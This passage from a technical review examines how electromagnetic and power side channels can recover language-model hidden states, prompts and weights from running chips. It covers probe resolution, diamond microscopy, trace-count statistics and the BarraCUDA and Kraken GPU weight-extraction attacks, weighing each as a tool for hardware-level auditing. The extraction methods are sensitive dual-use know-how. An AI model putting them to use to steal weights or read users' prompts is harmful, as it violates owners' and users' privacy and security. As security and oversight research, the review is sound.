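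Alhalawani and colleagues reduced the problem by centring the states. They computed the mean state μ, trained the decoder to predict the difference r = h − μ, and added μ back before ranking the tokens. This works because Wh = Wμ + Wr, and only Wr varies from state to state. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

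With the real states, centring lowered the mean similarity between different words from 0.60 to −0.01. *IsoScore* (2021) shows that subtracting the mean pushes the average similarity towards zero however the points are arranged, so this drop is weak evidence on its own. The gap between same-word and different-word pairs is better evidence, and it grew from 0.22 to 0.56. The most important test is whether centring helps the decoder with new words.

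### Words outside the training recordings

The researchers tested the decoder on 25 words left out of training. Without centring, its top guesses were often common tokens such as "I" and "the". Centring moved the guesses towards the right subject, such as "doctor" and "patient" for "clinic".

Changing the training objective to full-vocabulary cross-entropy helped even more. This objective multiplies each estimate by W to score all 128,256 tokens, and penalises the decoder when the true token gets a low probability. The researchers also tried adding a hardest-negative margin, which pushes the estimate away from the highest-scoring wrong token.

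| Training method | Median rank of correct token | Correct token in top 100 (%) | In top 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, without centring | 1,327 | 11.8 | not given |
| Cosine, with centring | 443 | 28.7 | 2.6 |
| Cosine and hardest-negative margin | 365 | 28.2 | 7.3 |
| Full-vocabulary cross-entropy | 55 | 63.8 | 0.0 |
| Cross-entropy and hardest-negative margin | 54 | 67.0 | 0.0 |

A median rank of 54 is within the top 0.05% of the vocabulary, far better than a random ordering, but a random ordering is too weak a baseline. The decoder was trained on words about health and privacy, and it did better on unseen words from the same domain. A decoder that always returned the average of its training states, whatever the trace, might also have ranked "clinic" well above most of the vocabulary. The study doesn't report this baseline, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement over random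 comes from the emissions.

The method that did best on the top 100 put the correct token in the top five in 0.0% of traces. Training with cross-entropy may have led the decoder to rank the 50 profiled words above everything else. A related but unseen word would then land just below fiftieth place, where the median rank lies. This is a guess, but anyone with the decoder's full rankings could check it.

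### From the hidden state to the prompt

The researchers also tried to reconstruct the prompt from the estimated state. They ran about 2.6 million prompts through the model in software and trained T5, a text-generating network, to reproduce each prompt from its hidden state. Then they gave T5 states estimated from emissions. Across 1,024 test prompts, the reconstructions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.82 to the originals, and 88.7% contained the keyword. One reconstruction was an instruction to echo the phrase "hello pregnancy".

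This experiment also lacks a baseline. The test prompts differed only in their keyword, so any instruction to say "hello" and some other word would resemble all of them. T5 had never trained on the exact wording, but its training data included 136,000 prompts generated from generic templates. The keyword was the token the model was about to produce, which the state decoder could already identify. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the emissions reveal anything about the context beyond that token.

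Exact hidden states contain far more information than the noisy estimate of one state that Alhalawani and colleagues had. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) reports an algorithm that reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, without error, from software copies of GPT-2 Small's hidden states at every position in the prompt. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) cites a proof that, under conditions GPT-2 meets, no two texts produce the same set of states. But the proof doesn't guarantee that a physical probe could tell two texts apart, because their states can differ by less than the measurement error.

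### What the result means for interpretability

The study recovered the identity of the next token, which an auditor can usually read in the model's output. Interpretability depends on the other information in the hidden state, and the researchers did not test whether their estimates preserved any of it. They treat the high similarity between states for the same word in different prompts as an advantage, because it makes the word easier to recognise. The remaining differences between those states matter more for explanation, since they may reflect why the model chose the word. A decoder that returned the same average vector for every occurrence of "cancer" would identify the word perfectly but discard those differences.

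The task also made the next token unusually prominent, because the prompt contained the keyword and told the model to repeat it. In ordinary text, several continuations may be plausible, and the hidden state has to represent all of them. The experiment covered only the final layer and included no probes for features and no intervention to find out what caused an answer. The guesses of "doctor" and "patient" for "clinic" suggest that a broad property such as "medical" might be recoverable, but they could also result from the decoder's choice of training words.

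Fu and colleagues came closer to this kind of content in one respect, because they recovered facts from earlier in a conversation and not just the next token. They built a circuit on a reconfigurable chip that read part of the stored memory of Qwen3.5-2B, and trained a decoder on the circuit's power draw. For 64 people whose conversations the decoder had not seen, it identified one private fact in 51 cases and a secret word in 49. Guessing among the four options would get about 16 right. However, the circuit had a single multiplier running at 10 MHz, and the researchers averaged repeated runs. They also trained the decoder for those particular facts, and it did not estimate the state itself.

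An auditor could meet some of the Raspberry Pi study's conditions more easily than a spy could. A developer has the weights of its own model, can copy hidden states as training labels, and can fix the clock speed and add a timing signal. But the measurement is worth making only where the software record is in doubt, so the auditor would have to train the decoder on a trusted machine and then use it on another. Alhalawani and colleagues describe this arrangement as part of a possible attack but report no test on a second board.

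To handle the variation they expect outside the laboratory, Alhalawani and colleagues propose recording the training traces over several sessions, finding the right window by matching patterns instead of using a timing signal, and using more specialised equipment to cope with a changing clock frequency. These proposals are sensible, but the team tested none of them on the language model. Liu and colleagues offer some support for the first, since their image decoder lost only about four percentage points when they remounted the probe on a reconfigurable chip. Alhalawani and colleagues also suggest that randomising the order of the multiplications would defeat the attack, so even a harmless change to the software might prevent a reading.

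They leave GPUs, with their higher clock rates and greater parallelism, to future work. On a GPU, Horvath and colleagues could count the tokens a language model generated while it processed 32 inputs at once. To recover one of the model's weights, they assumed they already knew the seven weights before it and recorded two million traces, averaging 500 for each input. They did not attempt to recover a hidden state.

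## Measurement resolution: what a probe can separate in space and time

The probe under the Raspberry Pi and the antenna one metre from the GPU each received emissions from a whole processor as one signal. An instrument's resolution is the smallest distance or time interval it can separate. If an observer could distinguish parts of a chip or steps of its clock during measurement, there would be less to separate during analysis. Better equipment would improve resolution, but only up to limits set by physics.

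### Distance and detail

A magnetic probe measures the combined field of every current within reach. A single long, straight wire shows why separation gets worse with distance. If the wire carries a current I at a depth h below the sensor, the vertical part of its field at a horizontal distance x is

B = (μ₀I / 2π) × x / (x² + h²)

where μ₀ is a physical constant. The field is zero directly above the wire and peaks at a distance h on either side, with opposite signs. The peaks are therefore 2h apart, however thin the wire is. Oliver, Martynowych and colleagues (2022), in *Vector Magnetic Current Imaging of an 8 nm Process Node Chip*, used this relation to measure depth in a circuit board. The peaks over the third layer were about 310 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) further apart than those over the top layer. This put the third layer about 155 micrometres deeper, consistent with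 the board's design.

Many wires run side by side on a chip, and their fields overlap. If the currents alternate in direction across the chip, in a pattern that repeats every L micrometres, the field at a height of z micrometres falls to e^(−2πz/L) of its strength at the wires. For a pattern that repeats every 100 micrometres, about half of the field remains at 10 micrometres, but less than one part in 40 trillion remains at 500 micrometres. A pattern that repeats every millimetre keeps about 4% of its strength at 500 micrometres. Fine detail therefore fades fastest with distance, and because the loss is exponential, a more sensitive probe recovers little of it.

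In *Magnetic Field Fingerprinting of Integrated Circuit Activity with a Quantum Diamond Microscope*, Turner, Langellier and colleagues (2020) compared two copies of the same reconfigurable chip. Their resolution was about 10 micrometres with the package removed and about 500 micrometres when they measured through the 500 micrometres of epoxy in an intact package.

### How much lies under a probe

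Oliver and colleagues also studied the GA106, an Nvidia GPU with 13.25 billion transistors on a 276-square-millimetre die (the piece of silicon inside the package), an average of 48 million per square millimetre. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Fu and colleagues cited earlier, write in *Rapid and high-sensitive NV-based microwave field imaging via digital lock-in amplification* that conventional scanning probes resolve details on the order of millimetres.

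A millimetre is roughly the size of a GPU's compute units. The full GA106 design has 30 multiprocessors, each with four sub-partitions that do the arithmetic. Even if these filled the whole die, each sub-partition would cover only 2.3 square millimetres, so a probe with millimetre resolution could at best pick up one sub-partition more strongly than its neighbours. It would receive the combined signal of about 110 million transistors. A square 10 micrometres across would contain about 4,800 transistors, and a square 1 micrometre across about 48. Current accelerators pack their transistors more densely.

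In their near-field experiments, Horvath and colleagues placed the probe over or beside one sub-partition of a small GPU. In the layer they studied, each multiprocessor they expected to be in use applied all the weights to different inputs, so one well-placed probe could in theory have been enough. They expect larger models to require probes over more multiprocessors.

### Near and far field

At a metre from an RTX 4090, a large consumer GPU, the same researchers had no such choice of position. They calculated where the far field begins by treating the die, 2.5 centimetres across, as the source. At 2,565 MHz the wavelength is about 11.7 centimetres, so

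R = 2D²/λ = 2 × 0.025² / 0.117 ≈ 0.011 metres

or about one centimetre. They caution that the die may not be the part that radiates. If the signal came from a 30-centimetre stretch of circuit board or cable, the formula would put the boundary at about 1.5 metres, beyond their antenna. The formula also works best for sources at least as large as the wavelength. For smaller ones, engineers often use λ/2π instead, which gives 1.9 centimetres here.

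In the far field, even an ideal antenna array cannot normally separate sources much closer together than half a wavelength, which at 2,565 MHz is about six centimetres, more than twice the width of the die. An observer at that range therefore cannot distinguish locations on the chip and has to separate its activities by time or frequency. Moving the antenna from 100 to 25 centimetres away strengthens the signal but does not reveal which multiprocessor produced it.

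### Packages and coolers

Getting a probe close to a large chip is difficult because the chip needs cooling. The small GPU in the near-field experiments has a flip-chip package, in which the wiring faces down and the back of the silicon faces up. It also has no heat spreader, the metal lid that covers many processors. In an earlier study, *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) removed the heat sinks from two small Nvidia boards and cooled them with a fan. A larger GPU produces much more heat, and *Kraken* warns that an RTX 4090 could shut down or be damaged without its heat sink or other suitable cooling.

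Leaving a metal lid or a liquid-cooled plate in place does more than keep the probe at a distance. A changing magnetic field drives currents in the metal that oppose it, so the field inside the metal falls by a factor of e over each skin depth,

δ = √(ρ / (πfμ₀))

where ρ is the metal's electrical resistivity and f is the frequency. In copper, the skin depth is about 1.3 micrometres at 2,565 MHz but about two millimetres at 1 kHz. A copper plate two millimetres thick therefore stops practically all of the clock-rate signal that would otherwise pass through it, while slow changes get through.

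Fast signals can still escape around the edges of the plate or along the power supply. *BarraCUDA* recovered weights with a probe between capacitors near the processor. On one board, this position was more convenient than one over the chip, although the signals there were also usable. But a power supply serves many parts of the chip at once, so a probe between the capacitors is much less able to separate signals by location.

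Memory stacked beside or on top of a processor adds currents and may put more material between the processor and the probe. None of the probe experiments described so far used a liquid-cooled accelerator with stacked memory, so it is unclear how much useful signal would reach its edges.

### Sampling rate and bandwidth

An oscilloscope records a voltage as a series of samples. It needs more than two samples per cycle to capture a given frequency, and several per clock cycle to show how the signal changes within that cycle. *BarraCUDA* reports that detecting leakage on GPUs clocked at 625 and 920 MHz required at least 5 billion samples a second, and that raising the rate to 20 billion brought no improvement. That minimum works out to about five to eight samples per clock cycle. If the same ratio applied at 2,565 MHz, an observer would need about 14 to 21 billion samples a second. Equipment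 this fast exists but is expensive.

Faster sampling helps less if the chip's timing is irregular. A GPU may do the same multiplication in a different clock cycle on each run. Horvath and colleagues recorded about 22 samples per cycle in their near-field work, then got a clearer signal by averaging over three to five cycles, which blurred most of the detail within each cycle.

Much coarser sampling can be enough for other purposes. Alhalawani and colleagues took only one sample every three clock cycles and could still recognise the words they had profiled. The power-cable sensor in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* took about one sample every 21,000 cycles of a 1 GHz clock, which was enough to identify operations.

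An instrument's bandwidth, the width of the range of frequencies it passes, also limits what it can record. In *BarraCUDA*, one probe detected no GPU signal over the surface of a chip, while another, sensitive to higher frequencies, detected one. Sampling the first probe's output at a higher rate would not have helped, because the probe had already filtered out the signal.

For the far-field experiment, Horvath and colleagues deliberately recorded a narrow band. They treated the GPU's clock as a carrier wave whose strength varies with the chip's activity:

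s(t) = A(t) cos(2πft + φ)

Here f is 2,565 MHz, φ is the phase of the wave, and A(t) is its varying strength, which carries the information. A radio receiver can multiply this signal by a wave of the same frequency, which shifts A(t) down to low frequencies, and then filter out the rest. The result varies slowly enough for an ordinary converter to sample, and the researchers took only 4 million samples a second.

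This method is convenient but loses temporal detail. The receiver kept a band 2 MHz wide, which carries about 2 million independent readings a second, so each reading covers about half a microsecond, or 1,280 clock cycles. The recording omits faster changes in A(t) and everything the GPU emitted at other frequencies, so no later analysis of it can restore them.

The observer must also choose the right frequency band in advance. The GPU's memory radiated much more strongly than its core clock, but Horvath and colleagues chose the clock because they expected it to depend more closely on the data. When they increased the batch size, monitoring software reported a clock frequency of 2,865 MHz. They found a negligible signal there but still detected leakage at 2,565 MHz, so they suspected that the clock was jumping between frequencies. Recording the whole spectrum would have avoided this choice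 but would have required much faster equipment.

### Imaging a chip with diamond

The quantum diamond microscope produces much finer magnetic images than a conventional probe. Its sensor is a diamond plate that lies directly on the chip and contains a thin layer of defects, each a nitrogen atom beside a gap in the crystal. The defects glow red under a green laser, but they dim when exposed to microwaves at a particular frequency near 2.87 GHz. A magnetic field shifts this frequency by about 28 kHz per microtesla; the Earth's field is around 50 microtesla. A camera records the glow while the microwave frequency changes, so each pixel measures the field at one spot.

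Turner and colleagues created known patterns of activity by placing clusters of ring oscillators, small circuits that switch back and forth continuously, in different regions of the reconfigurable chip. The images showed which region was active, and a machine-learning classifier could identify the chip's state even through the intact package. Each image took about five minutes per direction in which the defects measure the field.

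The images mainly showed the thick upper wires that distribute power. Turner and colleagues thought they probably could not distinguish the data signals in the thinner wires below. This seriously limits interpretability because a map of the power supply shows where a chip is busy but not which numbers it is processing.

Oliver and colleagues got closer to the wiring of a modern GPU by thinning the back of the GA106 until only 5 micrometres of silicon remained. They report a resolution of about one micrometre. They tested the instrument with steady currents in two wires at the edge of the die, each 11 micrometres wide and 8 micrometres apart. When both wires had the same voltage, the field of one overwhelmed that of the other. They could tell the wires apart only when they drove current through them in opposite directions, at different voltages. They also had to subtract the stronger background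 field of magnetised solder bumps, using an image taken without current. The experiment shows that such an instrument can separate neighbouring wires on a GPU, but the GPU was not running a program.

In *Quantum Diamond Microscopy for Non-Destructive Failure Analysis* (2025), Bisgin, Garsi and colleagues applied the method to the Apple A12, a phone processor packaged with memory stacked on top. They work for QuantumDiamonds, which makes the microscope. They used a steady current of 100 microamperes to trace the path to a cracked component on the underside of the package. Stacking therefore does not rule out imaging wiring near the package's surface. They say the method could be extended to measurements at megahertz and gigahertz frequencies.

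### Faster images of simpler targets

Several teams have made diamond imaging faster, using test wires and coils instead of working chips. *Quantum Diamond Microscope for Dynamic Imaging of Magnetic Fields* (2023) reports a temporal resolution of less than a millisecond. Oh, Lee and colleagues reached about 0.4 milliseconds in *Quantum diamond microscopy with optimized magnetic field sensitivity and sub-ms temporal resolution* (2023). Yin, Tang and colleagues imaged signals near 1 MHz in *Quantum Diamond Microscope for Narrowband Magnetic Imaging* (2024). Fu and colleagues imaged a 2.87 GHz field around a metal strip in seconds, far faster than earlier diamond imaging of this kind.

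The table compares these instruments with a conventional probe. The time listed for the probe is the interval between samples, while the times for the other instruments are either times per image or temporal resolutions.

| Study | Target | Finest detail | Area in view | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Reconfigurable chip without package | 10 µm | 3.7 × 3.7 mm | About 5 minutes per sensor direction |
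| Fu and colleagues | Metal strip at 2.87 GHz | 1.6 µm | 3.3 × 1.9 mm | Seconds |
| Yin and colleagues | Coils near 1 MHz | 2 µm | 0.3 × 0.3 mm | 1.2 seconds |
| *Quantum Diamond Microscope for Dynamic Imaging of Magnetic Fields* | Test wire | 10 µm or better | 0.27 × 0.27 mm | Under 1 millisecond |
| Horvath and colleagues | Small GPU, near field | No image | One probe position | 0.05 nanoseconds |

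A probe can detect a fast signal without being able to follow fast events. Yin and colleagues used a precisely timed series of microwave pulses to make the diamond respond to a band of frequencies about 30 kHz wide. They then accumulated its response over many cycles of a steady signal, which worked even though the camera could deliver at most 3,800 frames a second. A neural network's activity changes from one operation to the next, so the same accumulation would mix different operations together.

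The 2.87 GHz images have a similar limitation. That frequency is close to the clock rates of large GPUs, so a diamond might be able to map where the clock signal is strong on a bare die. But a GPU goes through nearly three billion clock cycles in a second, so an image that took a second to capture would show only their average.

### Infrared light and sensors inside the chip

Silicon is transparent to infrared light, which allows some measurements through the back of a chip. Horvath and colleagues used an infrared image to find the multiprocessors and decide where to place their probe. Such an image shows the chip's structure, which stays the same whatever program is running.

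A thermal camera can show activity on a chip. Bisgin and colleagues switched a chip's voltage on and off and looked for heat that varied at the same rhythm, with a sensitivity of 10 millionths of a degree. They found a hot spot at the damaged component, but needed the diamond microscope to see the current's path. Heat takes much longer than a clock cycle to spread and fade, so a thermal image cannot follow individual operations.

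Laser probing is much faster. The charge in a transistor slightly changes how it reflects infrared light, so engineers can focus a laser on one spot and watch the switching there. They normally have to repeat the computation many times and examine one spot after another. A spot of one square micrometre on the GA106 would contain 48 transistors on average. Oliver and colleagues point out that chips with stacked dies or power wiring on the back put metal in the way of infrared methods.

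A sensor built into the chip avoids measuring through the package. A ring oscillator can serve as this sensor because it slows down when the supply voltage drops. Counting its oscillations over a longer period gives a more precise voltage reading but coarser time resolution. Since neighbouring circuits share the supply, the voltage at one point also reflects activity elsewhere.

### Limits of physics and limits of cost

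Some of the diamond microscope's slowness comes from its camera. Yin and colleagues attribute most of the noise in each pixel to the rounding of camera readings, and estimate that the unavoidable randomness of light adds about a third as much. *High-Speed NV Ensemble Magnetic Field Imaging via Laser Raster Scanning* (2025) describes scanning the diamond with a laser beam instead of using a conventional camera. The time spent on each pixel then depends mainly on how long the light takes to reset the defects, which is a physical property of the sensor.

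Noise would limit the measurement even with a perfect camera. The sub-millisecond microscope in the table has a sensitivity of 4.1 nanotesla for one second of measurement. Noise grows with the square root of the factor by which the measurement is shortened, so if the diamond could respond within one cycle of a 2,565 MHz clock, the noise would be about 200 microtesla. The strongest field that Turner and colleagues observed, from 200 ring oscillators, was about 15 microtesla. Seeing a single cycle would therefore require a far more sensitive instrument or many repetitions of the same computation.

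The instrument would also produce a very large volume of data. Covering the GA106 at 10-micrometre resolution takes about 2.8 million pixels, and sampling each pixel 5 billion times a second would produce 14 quadrillion samples every second. This is an engineering limit, and an observer could reduce the volume by recording only a few regions or short intervals.

Even a complete and noiseless map of the field above a chip would not always be enough to identify the currents that produced it. Oliver and colleagues explain that different three-dimensional arrangements of current can produce the same field, although the field of a single flat layer has a unique solution. They isolated the middle of three circuit-board layers by imaging the outer two separately and subtracting their fields, but they had designed the board so that each layer could run alone. The layers of a working processor operate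 together, so an observer would need detailed knowledge of the design to narrow down the possible currents.

A cooperative manufacturer could supply that knowledge, as Nvidia did for the GA106 experiment, and might also supply a thinned chip with a special cooler. This would suit research on a laboratory copy, but an auditor who doubts the software record of a machine in service has to measure that machine, usually with its package and cooling in place.

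## Noise and parallel computation: how many repetitions a reading costs

When a probe can't isolate one multiplication from its neighbours, an observer can still look for it statistically by recording the chip many times and checking which part of the signal varies as predicted. The number of recordings needed depends on the noise, which here means everything in a trace that the observer isn't trying to read, so much of it comes from the chip's ordinary operation.

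### Where the noise comes from

The instrument adds noise of its own, from its amplifier and from rounding each sample, and nearby electronics add more. In their review, Horváth and colleagues treat this noise as random and independent between recordings. If so, averaging 100 recordings of the same computation reduces the random error to a tenth of that in a single recording.

Other circuits on the chip also switch during the measurement, which adds noise. The small GPU in *Kraken*, for example, shares its die with ordinary processor cores. A second program running on the GPU could add more noise, but *BarraCUDA* predicts that this will matter less on GPUs with few multiprocessors, because a neural network tends to fill them and the other program has to wait.

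Timing variations are a bigger problem because averaging misaligned traces blurs the signal. The GPUs in *BarraCUDA* had an unstable clock, and the timing of each group of threads varied from run to run. Elastic alignment, which stretches and compresses traces to match them at every point, weakened the leakage, so the team used it only to find where each weight affected the trace. To recover the weight, they shifted each raw trace as a whole until the relevant part lined up.

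Suppose that, because of poor alignment, the multiplication of interest is equally likely to fall in any of five clock cycles. An observer who examines one cycle captures it in a fifth of the traces, so the correlation falls to about a fifth. Summing all five cycles always captures it but includes five times as much noise variance, which divides the correlation by √5, or about 2.2. The number of traces needed grows as the inverse square of the correlation, so examining one cycle requires 25 times as many traces as perfect alignment, while summing all five requires five times as many. This probably explains why averaging over three to five clock cycles helped in *Kraken*.

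The last source of noise is the rest of the network's computation. While a chip multiplies the weight of interest by an input, it may carry out hundreds of other multiplications. These also depend on the input, so they repeat exactly when it does, and averaging recordings of the same input doesn't remove their noise. The observer has to vary the input so that the other multiplications change in ways unrelated to the prediction and average out.

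### The price of parallel work

Suppose that K similar units switch at the same moment. Their signals are independent, each has variance σ², and the observer can predict one of them perfectly. The total signal has variance Kσ², and its covariance with the prediction is σ², so the correlation is

ρ = σ² / (σ × √K σ) = 1/√K

To recognise the right candidate for a weight, the observer must distinguish this correlation from the correlation of a wrong candidate, which is ideally zero. A correlation r measured from N traces varies by chance, but the quantity ½ ln((1+r)/(1−r)) follows a roughly normal distribution with variance 1/(N−3). The difference between two such quantities has variance 2/(N−3), if they are independent. If the expected difference is to be z standard deviations, then

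N ≈ 3 + 8 × (z / ln((1+ρ)/(1−ρ)))²

*Power Analysis Attacks*, a 2007 textbook by Mangard, Oswald and Popp, gives a formula for estimating N, the number of traces needed. With z = 3.72, a given wrong candidate would score higher than the right one about once in 10,000 attempts. When ρ is small, the logarithm in the formula is close to 2ρ, so N is about 28/ρ², or 28K.

| Units switching at once (K) | Correlation with one unit | Traces needed |
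|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | About 2,750 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | About 277,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | About 27.7 million |

The number of repetitions therefore rises in proportion to K. This is a much milder problem than the exponential loss of detail with distance. Correlation belongs to a family of statistical methods called differential power analysis. Kocher (2011), one of the researchers who first documented these methods, reports that people have used them successfully even on complex devices with noisy measurements and unpredictable parallel operations.

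The formula is too optimistic in some respects. It considers one wrong candidate, while *BarraCUDA* tested 35,330 candidates for each 16-bit weight. With that many, three or four wrong ones would on average beat the right one by chance. Raising z to 5 reduces this to about one in a hundred, at the cost of 1.8 times as many traces. Candidates close to the true value are harder to rule out, because their predictions are similar. The formula also ignores the instrument. If the instrument's noise has E times the variance of one unit, and the observer averages m recordings of each input, the correlation becomes

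ρ = 1/√(K + E/m)

However large m is, the correlation can't exceed 1/√K.

The estimate is too pessimistic in other respects. A probe close to the chip picks up signals from nearby units more strongly than from distant ones, so the effective K can be small even on a large chip. The units also may not be independent, and some chip designs have leaked more as their parallelism increased.

### Weights from a GPU's general-purpose cores

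*BarraCUDA*, a 2023 preprint that Horvath and colleagues published at a security conference in 2025, was the first study to recover a network's weights from a GPU through a physical side channel. The team recovered the weights one at a time from a running total, as Joud and colleagues did on a microcontroller. The GPU keeps this total in a register and overwrites it as it adds each product, so the team predicted how many bits of the register would change for each candidate weight. They first had to disassemble the GPU program to find the order in which it added the products.

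They worked with two small Nvidia boards and the early layers of EfficientNet-B0, an image network with millions of weights. On the Jetson Nano, which has one multiprocessor and ran the network with 16-bit weights, they report recovering 9,564 parameters from two layers. The hardest parameters took up to 20 million traces, and recording took ten days. On the Jetson Orin Nano, which has eight multiprocessors and ran the network with 8-bit weights, they recovered 316 parameters from the first layer in one day of recording, using 300,000 traces on average and three million at most. In both cases they set the weights at random instead of training the network. This makes no difference to the multiplications, but it means the experiment did not recover anything the network had learned.

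Detecting leakage took far fewer traces than recovering values. On the Jetson Nano, a t-test with 30,000 traces was enough to show that the first weight affected the emissions. In the same kind of test with 37,000 traces, the bias of a filter showed up much more clearly than the weights, but recovering its value still took about five million traces.

The team also tested how parallelism affects the number of traces needed. On the Orin Nano, they increased the batch from one input to 16, which raised the number of threads in the first layer from 512 to 7,232. 500,000 traces were enough, compared with an average of 300,000 for a single input. The formula would predict about 14 times as many traces if all of those threads had switched at once, but the GPU can run only a limited number at once, and the rest run later. More work on a small GPU that is already busy therefore mostly makes the trace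 longer. K depends on the width of the hardware, so a larger model does not necessarily increase it unless it runs on a larger chip.

The team suggest using several probes at once on a large GPU, which would keep the effective K low but make the equipment more expensive.

Recovering weights takes computing time as well as traces. One set of traces can serve for many weights, and the team expect the number of traces to stay the same for deeper layers with 16-bit weights. But the analysis has to be done separately for each weight. It took about six minutes per 16-bit weight, even with the team's GPU software, which was typically ten times as fast as an existing program. At that rate, 9,564 parameters would take 40 days on one machine, and a billion would take about 11,400 years, or 11 years on a thousand machines. The work divides easily among machines, but a full recovery of even EfficientNet-B0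 was beyond the team's resources.

The 8-bit weights were also difficult to recover in deeper layers, because the Orin Nano adds four products in a single instruction. The register therefore depends on four unknown weights, which have 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible combinations. If three of the four inputs are zero, only 256 candidates remain. This method worked on a network with a single fully connected layer, where the team could choose the inputs. They were not sure whether it would work in the deeper layers of a real network, where the inputs come from earlier layers.

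### Turning neighbouring threads into signal

A GPU's matrix units, the Tensor Cores, do more multiplications at once than its general-purpose cores, so a method that follows a single thread picks up more noise. Horvath and colleagues dealt with this in *Kraken* by predicting more of the activity.

The 32 threads in a group, called a warp, normally execute the same instruction together. In the network they studied, one instruction multiplied each weight by 16 different inputs and wrote 16 new running totals. *BarraCUDA* had predicted the bit changes in one such total and treated the rest as noise. In *Kraken*, the prediction is the sum over all 16:

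P = HD(old₁, new₁) + HD(old₂, new₂) + … + HD(old₁₆, new₁₆)

HD is the Hamming distance. All 16 totals depend on the same unknown weight and on known inputs, so the observer has no additional values to guess.

The earlier model shows why this helps. If the observer can predict n of the K units, the covariance between the prediction and the total signal is nσ², and their standard deviations are √n σ and √K σ, so the correlation is √(n/K). With K = 10,000, increasing n from 1 to 16 raises the correlation from 0.01 to 0.04 and reduces the number of traces needed from 277,000 to about 17,300. The physical signal is the same in both cases, but the observer can predict more of it.

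With this method, the team recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of their two-layer image network on a Jetson Orin Nano. They chose the inputs so that three of every four were zero, which left one 8-bit weight to find at a time. They expect to need more traces when they can't choose the inputs. They recorded emissions from all the active multiprocessors. Each multiprocessor leaked some of the weights, but not every one leaked all of them.

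It is less clear how many traces the method saved. The paper gives the average as 300,000 traces in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, without explaining the difference. It contrasts this with the "millions" of traces in *BarraCUDA*, but that figure applies to the 16-bit weights and the most difficult 8-bit ones. *BarraCUDA*'s average for 8-bit weights on the same type of board was also 300,000. The new method may therefore have needed a third as many traces as *BarraCUDA*, or the same number. Either would be progress, because the Tensor Cores are a noisier target and the team ran the chip at 920 MHz instead of 625 MHz.

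A second improvement combines several moments in each trace that depend on the same weight. There are several because a convolution applies each weight to many parts of an image. The team added the samples from two or three of these moments, squared the result and compared it with the sum of the predictions. For one weight, combining three moments ranked the correct value first after just over 10,000 traces. Three equally good and independent observations should reduce the number of traces to about a third, so a fall from 100,000 to 10,000 would be surprisingly large. This weight may have been an easy one, or the probe may have been particularly well placed. The paper gives no average for the combined method, and the team stress that probe position still matters most.

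### A language model from one metre away

In their far-field experiments, Horvath and colleagues ran LLaMA-3.2-1B on the RTX 4090. They first used t-tests on 50,000 traces and found that the emissions clearly differed between fixed and random inputs. They then recorded 300,000 traces and found that changing a single weight in the first layer affected the signal, both for a weight in the matrix W_q and for one in W_k. These matrices are part of the attention mechanism, which lets the model combine information from different tokens.

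The test conditions were favourable because each batch consisted of 32 or 128 copies of the same input. Many threads therefore performed the same multiplication with the same numbers, which should strengthen the signal. A service that batches different users' prompts would not have this advantage. The traces also varied in timing, so the team combined t-test results from several alignments, which makes it more likely that a result crosses the threshold by chance.

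Recovering a weight was much harder. On this GPU, each register receives the sum of eight products, so a direct search would have to guess eight 16-bit weights at once. The team propose varying one input while holding the other seven fixed, so that the other seven products add up to an unknown constant with at most 2³² possible values. They count 5,106 plausible values for the remaining weight, which leaves about 22 trillion combinations. But an observer can't set the inputs to a language model's first layer individually, because each token has its own fixed list of them. The team suggest that getting around this might require lasers to force values inside the chip, or a method that targets the individual multiplications in the Tensor Cores.

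The demonstration took the first seven weights as known, which left 5,106 candidates for the eighth. With two million traces, recorded from one metre away through glass, the correct value for W_q had the highest correlation. Four wrong values scored higher than the correct one for W_k, and eleven did for W_v, so picking the top candidate each time would have recovered one weight out of three.

Random guessing would put the correct value around the middle of the list, with about 2,550 candidates ahead of it, so the emissions seem to contain information about individual weights even at one metre. But the team present these three weights as examples and do not say how many others they tried. At 25 centimetres and without the glass, one million traces gave better results than two million at the greater distance. The team describe the far-field attack as a proof of concept that is "not yet practical".

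### How the platforms compare

The table lists these results alongside those from the microcontroller experiments of Batina and colleagues and of Joud and colleagues. All the recordings were of electromagnetic emissions.

| Study | Chip | Clock (MHz) | Weight format | Traces for recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batina and colleagues | ATmega328P microcontroller | 20 | 32-bit, to about two decimals | 1,000 |
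| Joud and colleagues | Cortex-M7 microcontroller | 100 | 32-bit, nearly exact | 150,000 |
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano GPU | 920 | 16-bit | Up to 20 million |
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Orin Nano GPU | 625 | 8-bit | 300,000 on average |
| *Kraken* | Jetson Orin Nano, Tensor Cores | 920 | 8-bit | 100,000 or 300,000 on average |
| *Kraken* | RTX 4090 at one metre | 2,565 | 16-bit | 2 million, for one correct weight of three |

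Reading a weight generally takes more traces on a GPU, but the number does not closely follow the size of the chip. The Jetson Nano has an eighth as many general-purpose cores as the Orin Nano, yet some of its weights took far more traces to read. The number format, the observer's control over the inputs and the quality of the leakage model can evidently matter as much as parallelism.

Noise interferes less with recovering coarser properties, such as a network's architecture. In *AI Attacks AI*, Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay (2025) recovered the types and sizes of a small image network's layers with over 95% accuracy. The network ran on an Nvidia accelerator design that performs many operations in parallel, in a system that also ran Linux. They did not try to recover weights or inputs. The 2024 review by Horváth and colleagues shows the same pattern. Of the six GPU attacks it lists, five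 recovered an architecture, one (*BarraCUDA*) recovered weights, and none recovered an input.

The review also questions whether success on a few weights would extend to a whole network. Most of the studies it covers demonstrated their method on a single 3×3 filter, which has nine weights, and errors accumulate from one layer to the next. In simulations, the reviewers added random errors to the weights of trained image networks. MobileNet kept its accuracy above 77.8% only when the correlation between the altered and original weights was above 0.9994, while the best methods at the time achieved about 0.9975. If the variance of the errors fell in proportion to the number of traces, closing that gap would take about four times as many traces. Other networks tolerated more error. DenseNet-121, for example, needed a correlation of only about 0.997 to keep its accuracy above 80%. Low-precision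 weights may help, since an observer who picks the correct 8-bit value recovers that weight without error.

### Repeating one particular run

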